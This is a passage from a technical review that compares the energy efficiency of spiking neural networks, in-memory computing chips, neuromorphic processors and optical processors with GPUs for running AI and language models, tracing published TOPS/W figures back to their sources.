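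Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) combined these effects in one energy model in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*. They compared each spiking network with an ordinary "twin" of equal capacity, counting additions, multiplications, weight fetches, membrane potential updates and traffic between cores. Against a twin with 80% zeros, a spiking network with five time steps had to fire less than 5.7% of the time to use less energy. Traffic matters a lot in this result because the model assumes that sending one bit to a neighbouring core takes 3 picojoules, based on figures for Intel's first Loihi chip, while an addition takes 0.054 picojoules.

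They then measured firing rates in real networks and fed them into the model. For one image classifier, VGG16, on a standard set of small photographs (CIFAR-10), the results were:

| Time steps | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, spiking | Firing rate | Spiking energy ÷ ordinary energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 92.2% | 91.8% | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.24 |

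All three rates satisfy the simple rule, but the spiking network comes out ahead only at three steps, by 1%, where both versions are about ten points less accurate than they could be. Yan and colleagues even let the chip hold each weight across all the time steps, which removes the repeated fetches, though the chip must still send the spikes. Some designs can hold weights this way by delaying their spikes until they have processed several steps, but many can't.

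*STEP* (2025) reached a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind language models. Estimates of the energy saved by spikes often count 4.6 picojoules for a multiplication and addition and 0.9 for an addition alone, which suggests a fivefold gain. *STEP* adds memory traffic at 3.12 picojoules per bit, so reading one 8-bit weight takes about 25 picojoules, far more than either operation. The spiking transformer used slightly less energy for arithmetic than an ordinary transformer with low-precision numbers, but more in total once the benchmark counted memory access. This is partly because a spiking neuron must read and rewrite its potential at high precision in every time step.

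These are models of energy use, not measurements on chips, and they depend on assumptions about the hardware. In both, spikes save energy when activity is very sparse and the task needs few time steps.

### Multiplying inside the memory

In-memory computing aims to avoid fetching weights from memory. Its basic circuit is the crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a small device at each crossing. The device is often a memristor, a component with an adjustable conductance (how easily current flows through it) that it retains without power. Each conductance represents one weight.

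To multiply, the chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is its conductance times the voltage on its row. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that meet on a column wire add up. The current that leaves column *j* is therefore

$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

which is one entry of a matrix-vector multiplication. If two devices in a column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens and the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts, the column carries 2 + 3 = 5 microamperes. A grid of 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications and additions at once, and no weight moves. Negative weights take a second device, whose current the circuit subtracts.

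The rest of the machine is digital, so each row needs a converter (DAC) that turns a number into a voltage, and each column needs one (ADC) that turns the current back into a number. Every DAC serves a whole row and every ADC a whole column, so the energy per operation is roughly

$$E_{\text{op}} = E_{\text{device}} + \frac{E_{\text{DAC}}}{\text{columns}} + \frac{E_{\text{ADC}}}{\text{rows}}$$

Large arrays spread the energy used for conversion over many multiplications. If reading a column took, say, 1 picojoule, the ADCs in an array with 256 rows would use only about 4 femtojoules per operation. But simple devices hold only a few bits. An 8-bit weight might need two 4-bit devices in separate columns, and the chip might feed in an 8-bit input one bit at a time, in eight passes. The ADCs would then take 16 readings instead of one and use about 63 femtojoules per 8-bit operation, close to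 the floor of around 100 femtojoules that Katti and colleagues give for digital chips.

Converters need more energy with every extra bit of precision. In a column with 256 devices of 4 bits each, a one-bit input can produce any total from 0 to 3,840, and distinguishing all of them takes a 12-bit ADC. Designers therefore use coarser converters and accept rounding errors. Larger arrays would spread each converter's energy use over more devices, but distinguishing their totals would require even finer readings.

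The devices add errors of their own. Two memristors that the chip programs to the same value come out slightly different, and the values change with temperature and time. Phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the mix of crystalline and glassy material in each cell, drifts roughly by a power law:

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

With an exponent ν of 0.05, for illustration, a device would lose about 43% of its conductance between the first second and the end of the first day. The chip can scale up its results to compensate, but devices drift differently, so it also needs regular recalibration. Engineers train the network with added noise so that it tolerates the remaining error.

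In some newer grids, current can also leak along side paths through cells that the chip isn't reading. Designers usually block these paths with a transistor at every crossing, which takes up space. Katti and colleagues favour a ferroelectric diode, which needs no transistor because it lets current pass in only one direction. It has shown 5-bit storage, but the largest array they describe is 128 by 128 devices and holds 2 kilobytes.

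Memory makers have taken a more cautious route and put ordinary digital arithmetic units next to the storage cells of their chips. According to Patel and Singh, Samsung's version of high-bandwidth memory gives these units 4.92 terabytes of data a second, four times what the chip can send to an outside processor. An SK Hynix prototype generates about 330 tokens a second for one user, running a model with 6.7 billion weights. These units suit attention, which crossbars handle badly because both of the tables it multiplies are new each time. In one research design, AttAcc, the memory computes attention and a GPU runs the other layers, which made a model with 175 billion weights up to 2.67 times more energy-efficient. But the arithmetic units take up room that could have held data.

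### What the chips achieve

Katti and colleagues list Loihi 2 at 15 TOPS/W and SpiNNaker2 at 6.4, both above the 5.65 they give for Nvidia's 2022 H100. Both leads shrink when the figures are traced to their original sources.

The 15 TOPS/W figure comes from Intel's announcement of Hala Point, which describes the test in a footnote. Intel fed random noise to a network with 8-bit weights and 90% of its connections removed. Each neuron sent a message only when its value changed enough, about 10% of the time. With a tenth of the connections and a tenth of the activity, the network needed about 1% of the full network's multiplications.

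Intel also states that Hala Point can process 380 trillion 8-bit synapses a second, while its headline figure is 20 quadrillion operations a second. The difference suggests that the chips skipped most of those 20 quadrillion operations. At full power, 380 trillion synapses a second comes to about 0.15 trillion a second per watt. Skipping unnecessary operations saves work only in a network that has that many of them, and a network that classifies noise has no practical use.

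SpiNNcloud Systems sells SpiNNaker2, a digital chip that grew out of a project to simulate brains. The chip's figure of 6.4 TOPS/W comes from a design paper, *SpiNNaker 2* (2019), which warned that its numbers could still change. *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing* (2021) reported 1.47 to 1.75 TOPS/W, measured for 8-bit matrix multiplication on a test chip, and attributed part of the shortfall to a hardware bug. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) gives up to 2.7 TOPS/W at 8 bits for the finished chip with 152 processing elements, which is less than half the design figure.

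HERMES, an IBM research chip, does its multiplication in 64 crossbars of phase-change memory. Katti and colleagues list its efficiency as 9.76 TOPS/W when it reads each array in one phase, at low precision, and 2.48 TOPS/W when it reads in four phases for higher precision. It is therefore more efficient than the H100 in the first mode and much less efficient in the second. They consider its main limits to be the variation between its memory cells and the small number of weights it holds, and the energy its converters use to be a lesser one.

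NorthPole, also from IBM, is a digital chip without spikes or analog circuits. Its 256 cores each hold part of the weights in their own memory, and the chip uses no external memory while it runs a network. IBM reports that a rack of 288 NorthPole cards can do 60 quadrillion 8-bit operations or 115 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and draws about 30 kilowatts, including its servers and fans (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*). That is 2.0 TOPS/W at 8 bits and 3.8 at 4 bits.

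| Chip | Process | TOPS/W | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Intel 4 | 15 | 8-bit, very sparse test network fed with noise |
| SpiNNaker2 | 22 nm | 2.7 | 8-bit, finished chip, best mode |
| HERMES | 14 nm | 9.76 / 2.48 | chip only, low / high precision |
| NorthPole | 12 nm | 2.0 / 3.8 | whole rack at peak, 8-bit / 4-bit |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 5 nm | 5.65 | 8-bit, chip and memory, half the multiplications skipped |
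| Accelerator of 2026 | – | 16 to 22 | extrapolated from the H100 |

The last row projects the H100's rating forward four years at 30% to 40% a year, the rate at which digital chips improve. None of the neuromorphic chips clearly beats that projected rating, and 2.7 or 9.76 TOPS/W would have looked much better in 2022 than in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to the neuromorphic chips because most of them use older manufacturing processes, but the H100's rating includes the power of a large external memory that they don't use.

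### Language models on neuromorphic hardware

Peak ratings are a poor guide to how a chip runs a language model. Since 2024 a few teams have run language models on these chips, and the earliest strong result is again from IBM. Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, ran a compressed model with 3 billion weights on 16 cards in one server. It produced 28,356 tokens a second for 28 users, each of whom got a new token in just under a millisecond, and the cards drew 672 watts. On a coding test the compressed model solved 29.2% of problems, against 30.0% for the original on a GPU.

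NorthPole reportedly did 72.7 times more work per joule than an H100 GPU serving a single user, which is the least efficient way to run that GPU. With 16 users on the H100, NorthPole's lead falls to about 9 times. Against the smaller L4 GPU with 64 users, it is 2.2 times, although the L4 then took 46 milliseconds per token, 47 times as long as NorthPole. The calculation also assumes that each GPU draws the same power however few users it serves, so the true gap for a single user is probably a good deal smaller than 72.7 times.

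The 2025 results from DeBole and colleagues are a better guide because they cover the whole machine. The team ran Granite-3.3-8b, a model with 8 billion weights, on 84 cards in six servers. The system generated a token every 2.8 milliseconds for each of 28 users and drew a measured 10.0 kilowatts. If every card used its full allowance of 50 watts, the cards would account for only 4.2 kilowatts, and the servers and fans for the rest. Including the time to read the prompts, the system produced 9,552 tokens a second, using about 1 joule per token.

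Appuswamy and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the energy an H100 would use to run Granite. Their 3-billion-weight model had 14 layers, each much like one of Granite's 40. Multiplying the H100's energy per token at 16 users by 40/14, and by 1.53 for the rest of the server, gives about 0.9 joules. At the level of the whole system, NorthPole therefore seems to use about as much energy as the H100, a GPU from 2022, while answering each user about five times faster. That is impressive for a chip made with a much older manufacturing process, but it isn't a tenfold energy saving.

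Abreu, Zhu and colleagues chose a model to fit Intel's Loihi 2 chip in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025). The model has 370 million weights, each of which is −1, 0 or 1 (times a scaling factor), and it replaces attention with a running memory that the chip's neurons can hold locally. They estimate that, serving one user at a time, it would generate 41.5 tokens a second using 0.405 joules per token. The Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, generated about 14 tokens a second using 0.72 joules per token with an ordinary transformer of 400 million weights.

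The Loihi figures are estimates from a preliminary version, and the GPU models ran at 16-bit precision, which increases their energy use. Accuracy is the larger problem. The model averaged 39.6 on six language tests, while an ordinary transformer of the same size averaged 41.1. Qwen2, a more thoroughly trained model with 500 million weights, scored 51.1 and used about 0.79 joules per token on the Jetson. Compressing the model for Loihi did not reduce its accuracy, so the shortfall comes from the model and its training.

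| System | Weights | Tokens per second per user | Energy per token | Accuracy after compression (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 3 billion | about 1,000 | 0.024 J, cards only | 29.2% (30.0%), coding |
| NorthPole, 84 cards | 8 billion | about 360 | about 1 J, whole system | 56.8 (56.4), 19 tests |
| Loihi 2 | 0.37 billion | 41.5 | 0.405 J, estimated | 39.8 (39.6), 6 tests, on GPU |

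All three systems place memory next to the arithmetic, but none computes with the yes-or-no spikes of the textbook neuron. NorthPole has no spikes, and the Loihi 2 model passes 16-bit numbers between its neurons. Language models that do use spikes are much smaller. Patel and Singh describe SpikeGPT, which has up to 216 million weights, as the first to generate text with spikes throughout, and they say the largest spiking models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the models companies deploy today. BrainChip, an Australian maker of neuromorphic chips, aims to run a model with about 1.2 billion weights entirely on a device.

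### The capacity problem

Keeping all the weights on the chip saves energy but takes an enormous number of chips. NorthPole holds 224 megabytes, of which 192 are available for weights and intermediate results. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so with 0.2 gigabytes on each chip it needs

$$\frac{70\ \text{GB}}{0.2\ \text{GB}} = 350\ \text{chips}$$

One H100, with 80 gigabytes of external memory, could hold the same weights. The 350 NorthPole chips would use about 280,000 square millimetres of silicon, or four whole 300-millimetre wafers even with no waste.

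Real systems need still more chips, because each user's key-value cache has to fit as well. DeBole and colleagues list what several models require, all with 4-bit weights:

| Model | Chips needed for the weights alone | Chips in IBM's layout |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1, 3 billion | 8 | 16 |
| Granite-3.3, 8 billion | 21 | 84 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 52 | 104 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 313 | 440 |

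The cache limits how many people can share the machine. With conversations of up to 2,048 tokens, the 84-card system had room for 28 users. At 4,096 tokens it had room for only 14, so its output fell from 10,341 to 5,098 tokens a second even though the chips were no slower.

Long conversations make this far worse. By Patel and Singh's figures, the cache of the model LLaMA-3 8B grows to 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, or about 8.6 if the chip stores it in 8 bits. Even the smaller cache would fill about 45 NorthPole chips for a single user. Coding assistants and other AI agents routinely work with texts of this length, so a data centre would have to buy racks of chips to store conversations and would leave most of their arithmetic capacity unused.

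Denser memory could solve the problem, which is the best reason to care about memristors. They store several bits in one small cell, keep them without power, and can be stacked in layers on top of ordinary circuits. Katti and colleagues expect that a 100-megabyte array of their ferroelectric diodes could fit in roughly the space of the present prototype. The prototype holds 2 kilobytes, so storing 70 gigabytes would take about 35 million prototypes.

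### Software and training

Spiking networks are hard to train because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change whether a neuron fires. Training relies on working out how such changes would affect the error. Since a neuron's output changes only when it crosses its firing threshold, the slope is zero almost everywhere, and the error signal can't pass back through the layers. Researchers get around this with surrogate gradients, which replace the spike's slope with that of a smooth curve during training. They can also train an ordinary network and convert its values into firing rates, but an accurate conversion usually takes many time steps, each of which adds computation.

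Engineers must train networks for in-memory chips to tolerate the chips' noise and low precision. NorthPole is digital, but IBM still needed two weeks on eight H100s to recover the accuracy of the 8-billion-weight model after compressing it. Engineers train almost all networks for neuromorphic hardware on GPUs and then transfer them. Loihi and SpiNNaker chips support on-chip learning, but nobody has trained a large language model (LLM) on them, and Mamaluy and colleagues expect LLM training to stay on GPUs and TPUs because neuromorphic chips have too little throughput.

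Neuromorphic chips also have limited software tools. A developer can run a new model on a GPU in an afternoon with free software. To run their model on Intel's Loihi 2, Abreu and colleagues wrote their own low-level code for the neurons and replaced the square-root and sigmoid calculations with lookup tables. They also needed extra neurons to add up a layer's values for the normalisation step, which rescales them. Parts of Intel's software are open only to members of its research community. A chipmaker with enough money could fix all of this, but companies build good tools for chips that already have many users.

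### Data centres, or sensors and robots

Katti and colleagues make the optimistic case that chips combining analog circuits, in-memory computing and new memory materials can plausibly become 10 to 100 times more energy-efficient within 10 to 20 years, using factories much like today's. Mamaluy and colleagues suggest that an analog cell with two transistors and one capacitor could replace the thousands of switches in a digital multiplication with a few small movements of charge, which would bring it within their target range. Neural networks also tolerate errors, so their circuits can work at energies too low for ordinary logic to be reliable. Izhikevich's *Spiking Manifesto*, the boldest claim that Katti and colleagues cite, proposes to imitate transformers with spikes and lookup tables using 10,000 times fewer computational resources, but nobody has built a chip that demonstrates this.

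The gain of 10 to 100 times is relative to digital chips of 2020 made in a 28-nanometre process, which was already old by then. At 30% a year, ordinary chips would improve about 14-fold in ten years, so a 10-fold gain would leave the new chips behind, while a 100-fold gain would put them clearly ahead. If only the multiplication improved that much, the whole machine would gain a factor of about two. Mamaluy and colleagues note that Loihi, SpiNNaker and other digital neuromorphic chips use the same transistors as GPUs, so their savings have to come from computing less and moving less data, which depends on the task.

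Neuromorphic chips suit sensors and robots. Most of what a camera sees doesn't change from one moment to the next, so activity is naturally sparse. Event cameras take this furthest, because each pixel sends data only when its brightness changes. The data arrives one piece at a time and needs an immediate answer, so a GPU can't batch many users' requests to spread out the work of loading each weight. The networks are also small enough to fit on the chip. Intel reports that Loihi systems have solved small problems of this kind with 100 times less energy than ordinary processors, and up to 50 times faster.

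Nearly all of these conditions are reversed in a data centre, where there are always many requests to combine, the models are huge and the texts are long. Katti and colleagues are optimistic about the technology, but they think operators are unlikely to install racks of neuromorphic chips beside GPUs in the near future. They expect an earlier market in robots, wearable devices and autonomous sensors, and mention an insect-sized drone that steers with a Loihi chip. Riaz expects these chips to work alongside GPUs. BrainChip already sells a neuromorphic chip for cameras and sensors with very little power to spare. Processing the data on the device also keeps private images and medical readings off the network.

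## Optical processors: multiplying with light

An optical processor multiplies and adds with light, as the crossbar of an in-memory chip does with electric current. It sets the brightness of a beam to represent each input and sends the beam through a component that lets only a fraction of the light pass. That fraction is the weight, so the brightness of the outgoing beam represents the input times the weight. A light sensor that collects many such beams adds the products.

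The main attractions of using light are that a waveguide, the strip of silicon that carries light across a chip, needs no charging, and that beams of different colours can share it without disturbing one another. An electrical wire has to charge up whenever its signal changes, and a long wire charges slowly. Speed is less of an attraction, because light in a silicon chip travels at 0.3 to 0.5 times its speed in empty space, about as fast as a signal in a well-designed electrical line, as Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*.

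Optical processors could save energy because, as they get wider, the number of multiplications grows faster than the number of conversions to and from light. To multiply a list of *N* numbers by an *N* × *N* table, the processor converts *N* numbers into light and *N* results back, but performs *N*² multiplications. A processor 8 numbers wide gets 4 multiplications out of each conversion, and one 128 wide gets 64. Optical processors therefore need to be wide to be efficient, but the physics of light makes them hard to widen.

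### One number's path through the machine

Suppose a neural network layer sends the processor the number 96, stored in 8 bits on a scale from −128 to 127. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns it into a voltage at 0.75 of the full range. The voltage drives a modulator, which works like a very fast shutter in front of a laser. At an input of zero the shutter is half open, so negative inputs can dim the beam and positive ones can brighten it.

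Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) model this chain in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*. They use only the middle of the shutter's range, between 20% and 80% open, because brightness changes almost linearly with voltage there. In their scheme, the shutter encodes the number 96 by letting through 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 72.5% of the laser's light.

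The beam then meets its weight, say 0.4. Brightness can't be negative, so the chip splits the beam between a "plus" sensor and a "minus" sensor, and electronics subtract one reading from the other. For a weight of 0.4 the split is 70% to 30%:

$$0.725 \times 0.7 - 0.725 \times 0.3 = 0.29$$

The half-open shutter would contribute 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of this 0.29 even if the input were zero. A filter removes that constant part and leaves 0.09, which is 0.3 times the product of 0.75 and 0.4. The beams from all the other inputs fall on the same two sensors, so the remaining signal gives the whole sum for one row of the table. An amplifier turns the weak current into a voltage, and a second converter (ADC) turns that into an 8-bit number. In most designs, digital circuits then rescale the result, apply the small step between layers, and store the number until the next layer needs it.

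Zhu and colleagues describe the cost of the two ends of this path with simple formulas. A converter that handles *b* bits, *f* times a second, uses

$$P_{\text{converter}} = F \times 2^{b} \times f$$

where *F* is a figure of merit for the circuit. At the 15 femtojoules that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume for a billion conversions a second, an 8-bit converter uses 3.8 milliwatts and a 4-bit one 0.24. The laser needs

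$$P_{\text{laser}} = \frac{10^{(S+L)/10} \times 2^{b}}{\eta} \times \frac{1}{1-10^{-R/10}}$$

Here *S* is the signal strength the sensor requires and *L* is the loss along the way, both in decibels. *b* is the number of output bits, and η is the share of the laser's electricity that becomes light. The last factor accounts for shutters that never go fully dark, where *R* measures the contrast between open and closed. The laser power needed doubles with each extra bit and with every 3 decibels of loss.

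Lasers also waste electricity, because light is hard to make on silicon. A laser on a chip made of indium phosphide, a material suited to producing light, can turn about 35% of its electricity into light. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put the figure at around 9% for such lasers once they are bonded onto silicon.

### Where the weights sit

The designs differ mainly in the component that holds the weight, and each component limits the width of the processor in its own way.

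A microring is a tiny loop of waveguide next to a straight one. Light enters the loop only if a whole number of its wavelengths fits around the loop, so the ring diverts one colour from the passing beam. Warming the ring shifts that colour slightly. In a microring bank, every input has its own colour, and each ring sends an adjustable share of its colour to the plus sensor and the rest to the minus sensor.

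The number of colours is limited because a ring also responds to other wavelengths at regular intervals. All inputs have to fit into one such interval, which is typically about 1 terahertz wide. A beam that changes *f* times a second spreads over a band about *f* wide, and the ring's resonance has to be about ten times wider than that or it will distort the signal. The number of inputs is therefore at most

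$$N = \frac{\text{interval}}{10 \times f}$$

which gives 100 inputs at 1 billion samples a second but only 10 at 10 billion. Running the bank ten times faster makes it ten times narrower. A bank of four rings that one group built for high-speed signals could by the same reasoning have served at most 24 inputs.

An optical crossbar splits each input beam evenly across all the output lines, with an adjustable absorber at each crossing. All the beams can be the same colour, so the available spectrum doesn't limit the crossbar's width. But ordinary couplers waste light when they merge beams, and in a crossbar *N* lines wide, at most 1/*N*² of an input's light can reach a given sensor, even if every absorber is fully clear. According to formulas from Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, a crossbar 100 lines wide would need roughly 86 milliwatts of laser light for each input, close to the practical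 limit of about 100. Its lasers would together draw about 95 watts of electricity to support 20 trillion operations a second, or about 0.2 TOPS/W.

The third component is the Mach-Zehnder interferometer, which splits a beam in two, slightly delays one half and recombines them. The halves reinforce or cancel each other depending on the delay, so a small heater on one arm can steer the light between two outputs by changing the delay. A mesh of many interferometers can represent any table of weights, but a beam has to pass through as many as *N* + 1 of them and loses some light in each.

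In a mesh 64 wide whose splitters lose 0.23 decibels each, light passing through 65 splitters loses 15 decibels. Sharing each input among 64 outputs reduces the light at each output by another 18, so the total loss is 33 decibels and about one part in 2,000 of the light reaches a given sensor. In *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators*, Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir (2026) estimate that a practical chip without built-in amplifiers can tolerate a loss of 15 to 20 decibels. They propose tiles of only 4 × 4, with a fresh signal at the edge of every tile, but a tile that small gets just two multiplications from each conversion. *LightIN*, a programmable interferometer chip, also works with 4 × 4 matrices, although it can run two at once by sending light through from both ends.

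Free-space optics avoids the crowding on a flat chip. Lenses spread the light from each source along one row of a panel of pixels, like a small display, and each pixel dims the light according to its weight. Other lenses focus the light from each column onto a sensor. A single panel can hold about 4 million weights, but builders then have to shrink the lenses and keep everything aligned. Diffractive processors send light through etched patterns that do the calculation as the waves spread and overlap. They need very few parts and almost no power, but their weights are fixed once etched into the glass.

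### What each design could reach at best

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues at IBM's laboratory near Zurich and the universities of Heidelberg and Münster used such calculations to estimate upper limits for the three on-chip designs. The estimates include the lasers, modulators, converters, amplifiers and the power that holds the weights in place. They required a signal 50 times stronger than the noise, which gives roughly the accuracy of a digital chip with 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights. They compared the estimates with two existing chips.

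| Design | Width | TOPS/W | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microring banks | up to 100 | up to 15 | simulated |
| Optical crossbars | up to 100 | up to 0.4 | simulated |
| Interferometer meshes | up to 800 | up to 10 | simulated |
| Lightmatter's processor | 128 | 0.81 | built |
| IBM's HERMES | 256 | 9.76 | built |

The ceilings are high because the model treats the passive waveguides as perfect and leaves out memory and digital circuits. The high figures also depend on weights that need no power to hold their value. If each ring had a 2-milliwatt heater, a 100-wide bank running at 1 billion samples a second would use 20 watts to hold its weights while doing 20 trillion operations a second, which limits its efficiency to 1 TOPS/W.

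Even with weights that need no power, 15 TOPS/W looks hard to reach. Based on the paper's component values, the converters and amplifiers of that bank would draw about 3.8 watts, which limits it to about 5 TOPS/W, excluding the lasers. Running it ten times faster would raise this to about 10 TOPS/W, but 100 colours at that speed need 10 terahertz of spectrum, ten times what a typical ring offers. The mesh figure assumes splitters that lose much less light than today's. With a loss of 0.23 decibels per splitter, the lasers of a 64-wide mesh would draw about 13 watts for 8 trillion operations a second, which is under 1 TOPS/W.

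IBM has an interest in the comparison because it made HERMES, which computes with electric current and comes out far ahead of Lightmatter's chip, the only optical processor in the table that has been built. The table gives only the figure for HERMES's low-precision mode; the higher-precision mode reaches 2.48 TOPS/W. However, the Heidelberg group builds optical processors, so the team had no obvious reason to understate their performance. Whatever the bias, the best ceilings are below the 16 to 22 TOPS/W that an ordinary accelerator would reach in 2026 at the usual pace of improvement. Wider chips, lower losses and more spectrum could raise the ceilings, but digital chips will improve in the meantime.

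### Why attention is harder than fixed weights

Zhu and colleagues simulated a more complete machine, including its memory, and reached a more hopeful result. They compared three designs, each with 8 × 8 cores, 12 colours of light, 8-bit numbers and a clock of 5 billion ticks a second. The crossbar, which uses fast modulators for both of the tables it multiplies, was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200 of 2024. The interferometer mesh and the microring bank had heavy overheads.

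The winning design, *Lightening-Transformer*, is earlier work led by Zhu, and the simulator comes from the same group. The GPU figures are the vendor's peak ratings. The simulation supports the claim that a well-designed optical machine could compete, but nobody has yet built and measured one that does.

In all three designs, converting electrical signals into light used more energy than the lasers or the movement of data. The energy rose steeply with precision, as the 2*ᵇ* in the formulas implies, which Zhu and colleagues call the precision wall. Larger cores and more colours improved efficiency, while increasing the clock speed brought diminishing gains. *What is next for LLMs?*, a review of optical chips for language models, reports that converters also filled more than half the chip in some designs.

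The simulation also compared a layer with fixed weights to attention, using the same number of multiplications for each. In the fixed layer, the processor sets the weights once and reuses them for many inputs, which spreads the work of setting them over all the inputs. In attention, both tables are new each time, so the processor has to convert both.

This is almost hopeless for an interferometer mesh, because each heater's setting depends on the whole table of weights. A computer must first break the table down into a sequence of rotations, which for a 12 × 12 table takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, or 7.5 million ticks of the simulated clock. The heaters then take 1 to 10 microseconds to settle, according to Jahannia and colleagues.

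Phase-change weights switch faster, in 10 to 100 billionths of a second, but they wear out after about a million to a hundred million changes. At a million changes a second, even the most durable would last less than two minutes.

Microring banks have trouble with signs. Light can only be bright or dark, so when both tables contain negative numbers, the processor has to split each into a positive and a negative part:

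$$(X_+ - X_-)(W_+ - W_-) = X_+W_+ - X_+W_- - X_-W_+ + X_-W_-$$

One multiplication has become four, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that the extra hardware or time raises the cost two to four times.

In Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, the answer is DUET, a processor built from cells that avoid this split. Each cell encodes the sum of two numbers in one branch and their difference in another, and the difference between the squares gives the product:

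$$(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2 = 4ab$$

The formula also works for negative numbers. The team ran the attention steps of a small language model with 25.8 million weights on the chip at 5-bit precision, and did the rest on a digital computer. The text stayed on topic but contained grammatical slips and invented facts, which a model of that size would produce on any hardware.

The prototype uses heaters and handles 12,500 sets of numbers a second. At four multiplications per set, one of its cells would need about 42 seconds for the roughly 2.1 million multiplications in the attention task that Zhu and colleagues simulated. The team projects that a version with modulators about a million times faster than the prototype's could reach 9.52 TOPS/W with fixed weights but only 4.60 when both tables change. In both cases, the converters and amplifiers would use most of the power.

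An optical processor also wastes energy when idle because its laser stays on, whereas a digital chip's multipliers use less power when idle. Jahannia and colleagues point out that an optical processor busy half the time uses roughly twice as much energy for each answer as one that is always busy. Processors running language models are often idle while data arrives from memory, so this waste would be worst in the work that data centres do most.

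### What the prototypes have done

Two companies published papers on optical processors in *Nature* in April 2025. The processor from the American start-up Lightmatter is the closest anyone has come to an optical version of a general AI accelerator. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, it combines six chips, 50 billion transistors and about a million optical components in one package, and performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. It ran an image classifier (ResNet), a language model (BERT) and a program that plays Atari games without retraining. On one image test it kept 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic, according to *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026).

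Lightmatter achieved this precision partly through a number format in which each block of numbers shares one scale factor, so the analog circuits only handle values of similar size. The chip also amplifies the signal before the ADC reads it, which preserves small values but risks clipping the largest. The processor is only partly optical, since light broadcasts the inputs across the chip while electronic circuits hold the weights and add up the results.

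The processor's 0.81 TOPS/W is about a seventh of the H100's rating of 5.65, although the H100 figure assumes that the chip can skip half its multiplications. The power figure covers the processor itself, but in Lightmatter's racks, up to eight of these processors share a server with two ordinary ones, which also need power. Lasers that were 9% to 35% efficient would draw about 5 to 18 watts to produce the 1.6 watts of light.

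The other *Nature* chip, PACE, comes from Lightmatter's rival Lightelligence, whose staff wrote the review by Liu and colleagues. PACE multiplies a 64 × 64 table in about 3 nanoseconds, with an average accuracy of 7.61 bits. Its inputs are only one bit each, so each input beam is either on or off. After each pass, the chip compares the results with a set of thresholds and feeds the resulting pattern back in until it stops changing.

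This procedure solves optimisation problems, such as dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that PACE does this 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. This figure measures delay rather than energy, and the task makes up little of today's AI computing.

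*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow et al., 2025) describes a Microsoft machine that uses free-space optics. Sixteen tiny LEDs shine through a liquid-crystal panel onto 16 sensors, giving 256 weights, each stored to 9 bits. Analog circuits apply the step between layers and send the signal back to the LEDs. The loop repeats about every 20 nanoseconds until the signal settles, and then an ADC reads it. This avoids most conversions between analog and digital. The signal is also drawn to the same resting point each time, which partly corrects small errors along the way. The method only works for networks that settle into a stable state, which most current language models don't do.

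The machine classified images of handwritten digits and clothing. Its answers on the full test sets matched those of a digital simulation for 99.8% of the images. By reusing the same hardware over time, it ran networks with 4,096 weights. But a digital computer first compressed each image from 784 pixels to 16 numbers. In the small version, this compression took 12,544 weights, about 49 times as many as the optics held.

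Kalinin and colleagues project that a machine with 25 modules and 100 million weights would draw 800 watts and reach 500 TOPS/W, over 100 times the efficiency of leading GPUs. Nobody has built this machine, which would need LEDs about ten times faster than those in the present hardware and almost 400,000 times as many weights.

Taichi, a Chinese design from 2024, computes with diffraction. *Integrated photonic computing* (Qin, Pong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Taichi has an efficiency of 160 TOPS/W and a network of 13.96 million artificial neurons, built by connecting several small chips in sequence. A neuron count is a poor guide to how many separate weights a machine can hold or change. In diffractive designs, much of the computing power usually comes from structures that stay fixed after manufacture, so these figures aren't directly comparable with a GPU's.

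The clearest example of what a whole optical system achieves today is the processor described in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026). Its crossbar has nine inputs and three outputs and does both the weighting and the adding with light. The crossbar and its electronics fit in a standard rack, and the system runs networks written in PyTorch, a common programming tool for AI.

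A single pass had an average error of 19.4%. Averaging four passes cut the error to 10.9% but quartered the speed. With averaging, the processor recognised 98.1% of handwritten digits but only 72.0% of a sample of 400 small colour photographs. Loading a new set of weights took 62 milliseconds, mainly because the control electronics were slow.

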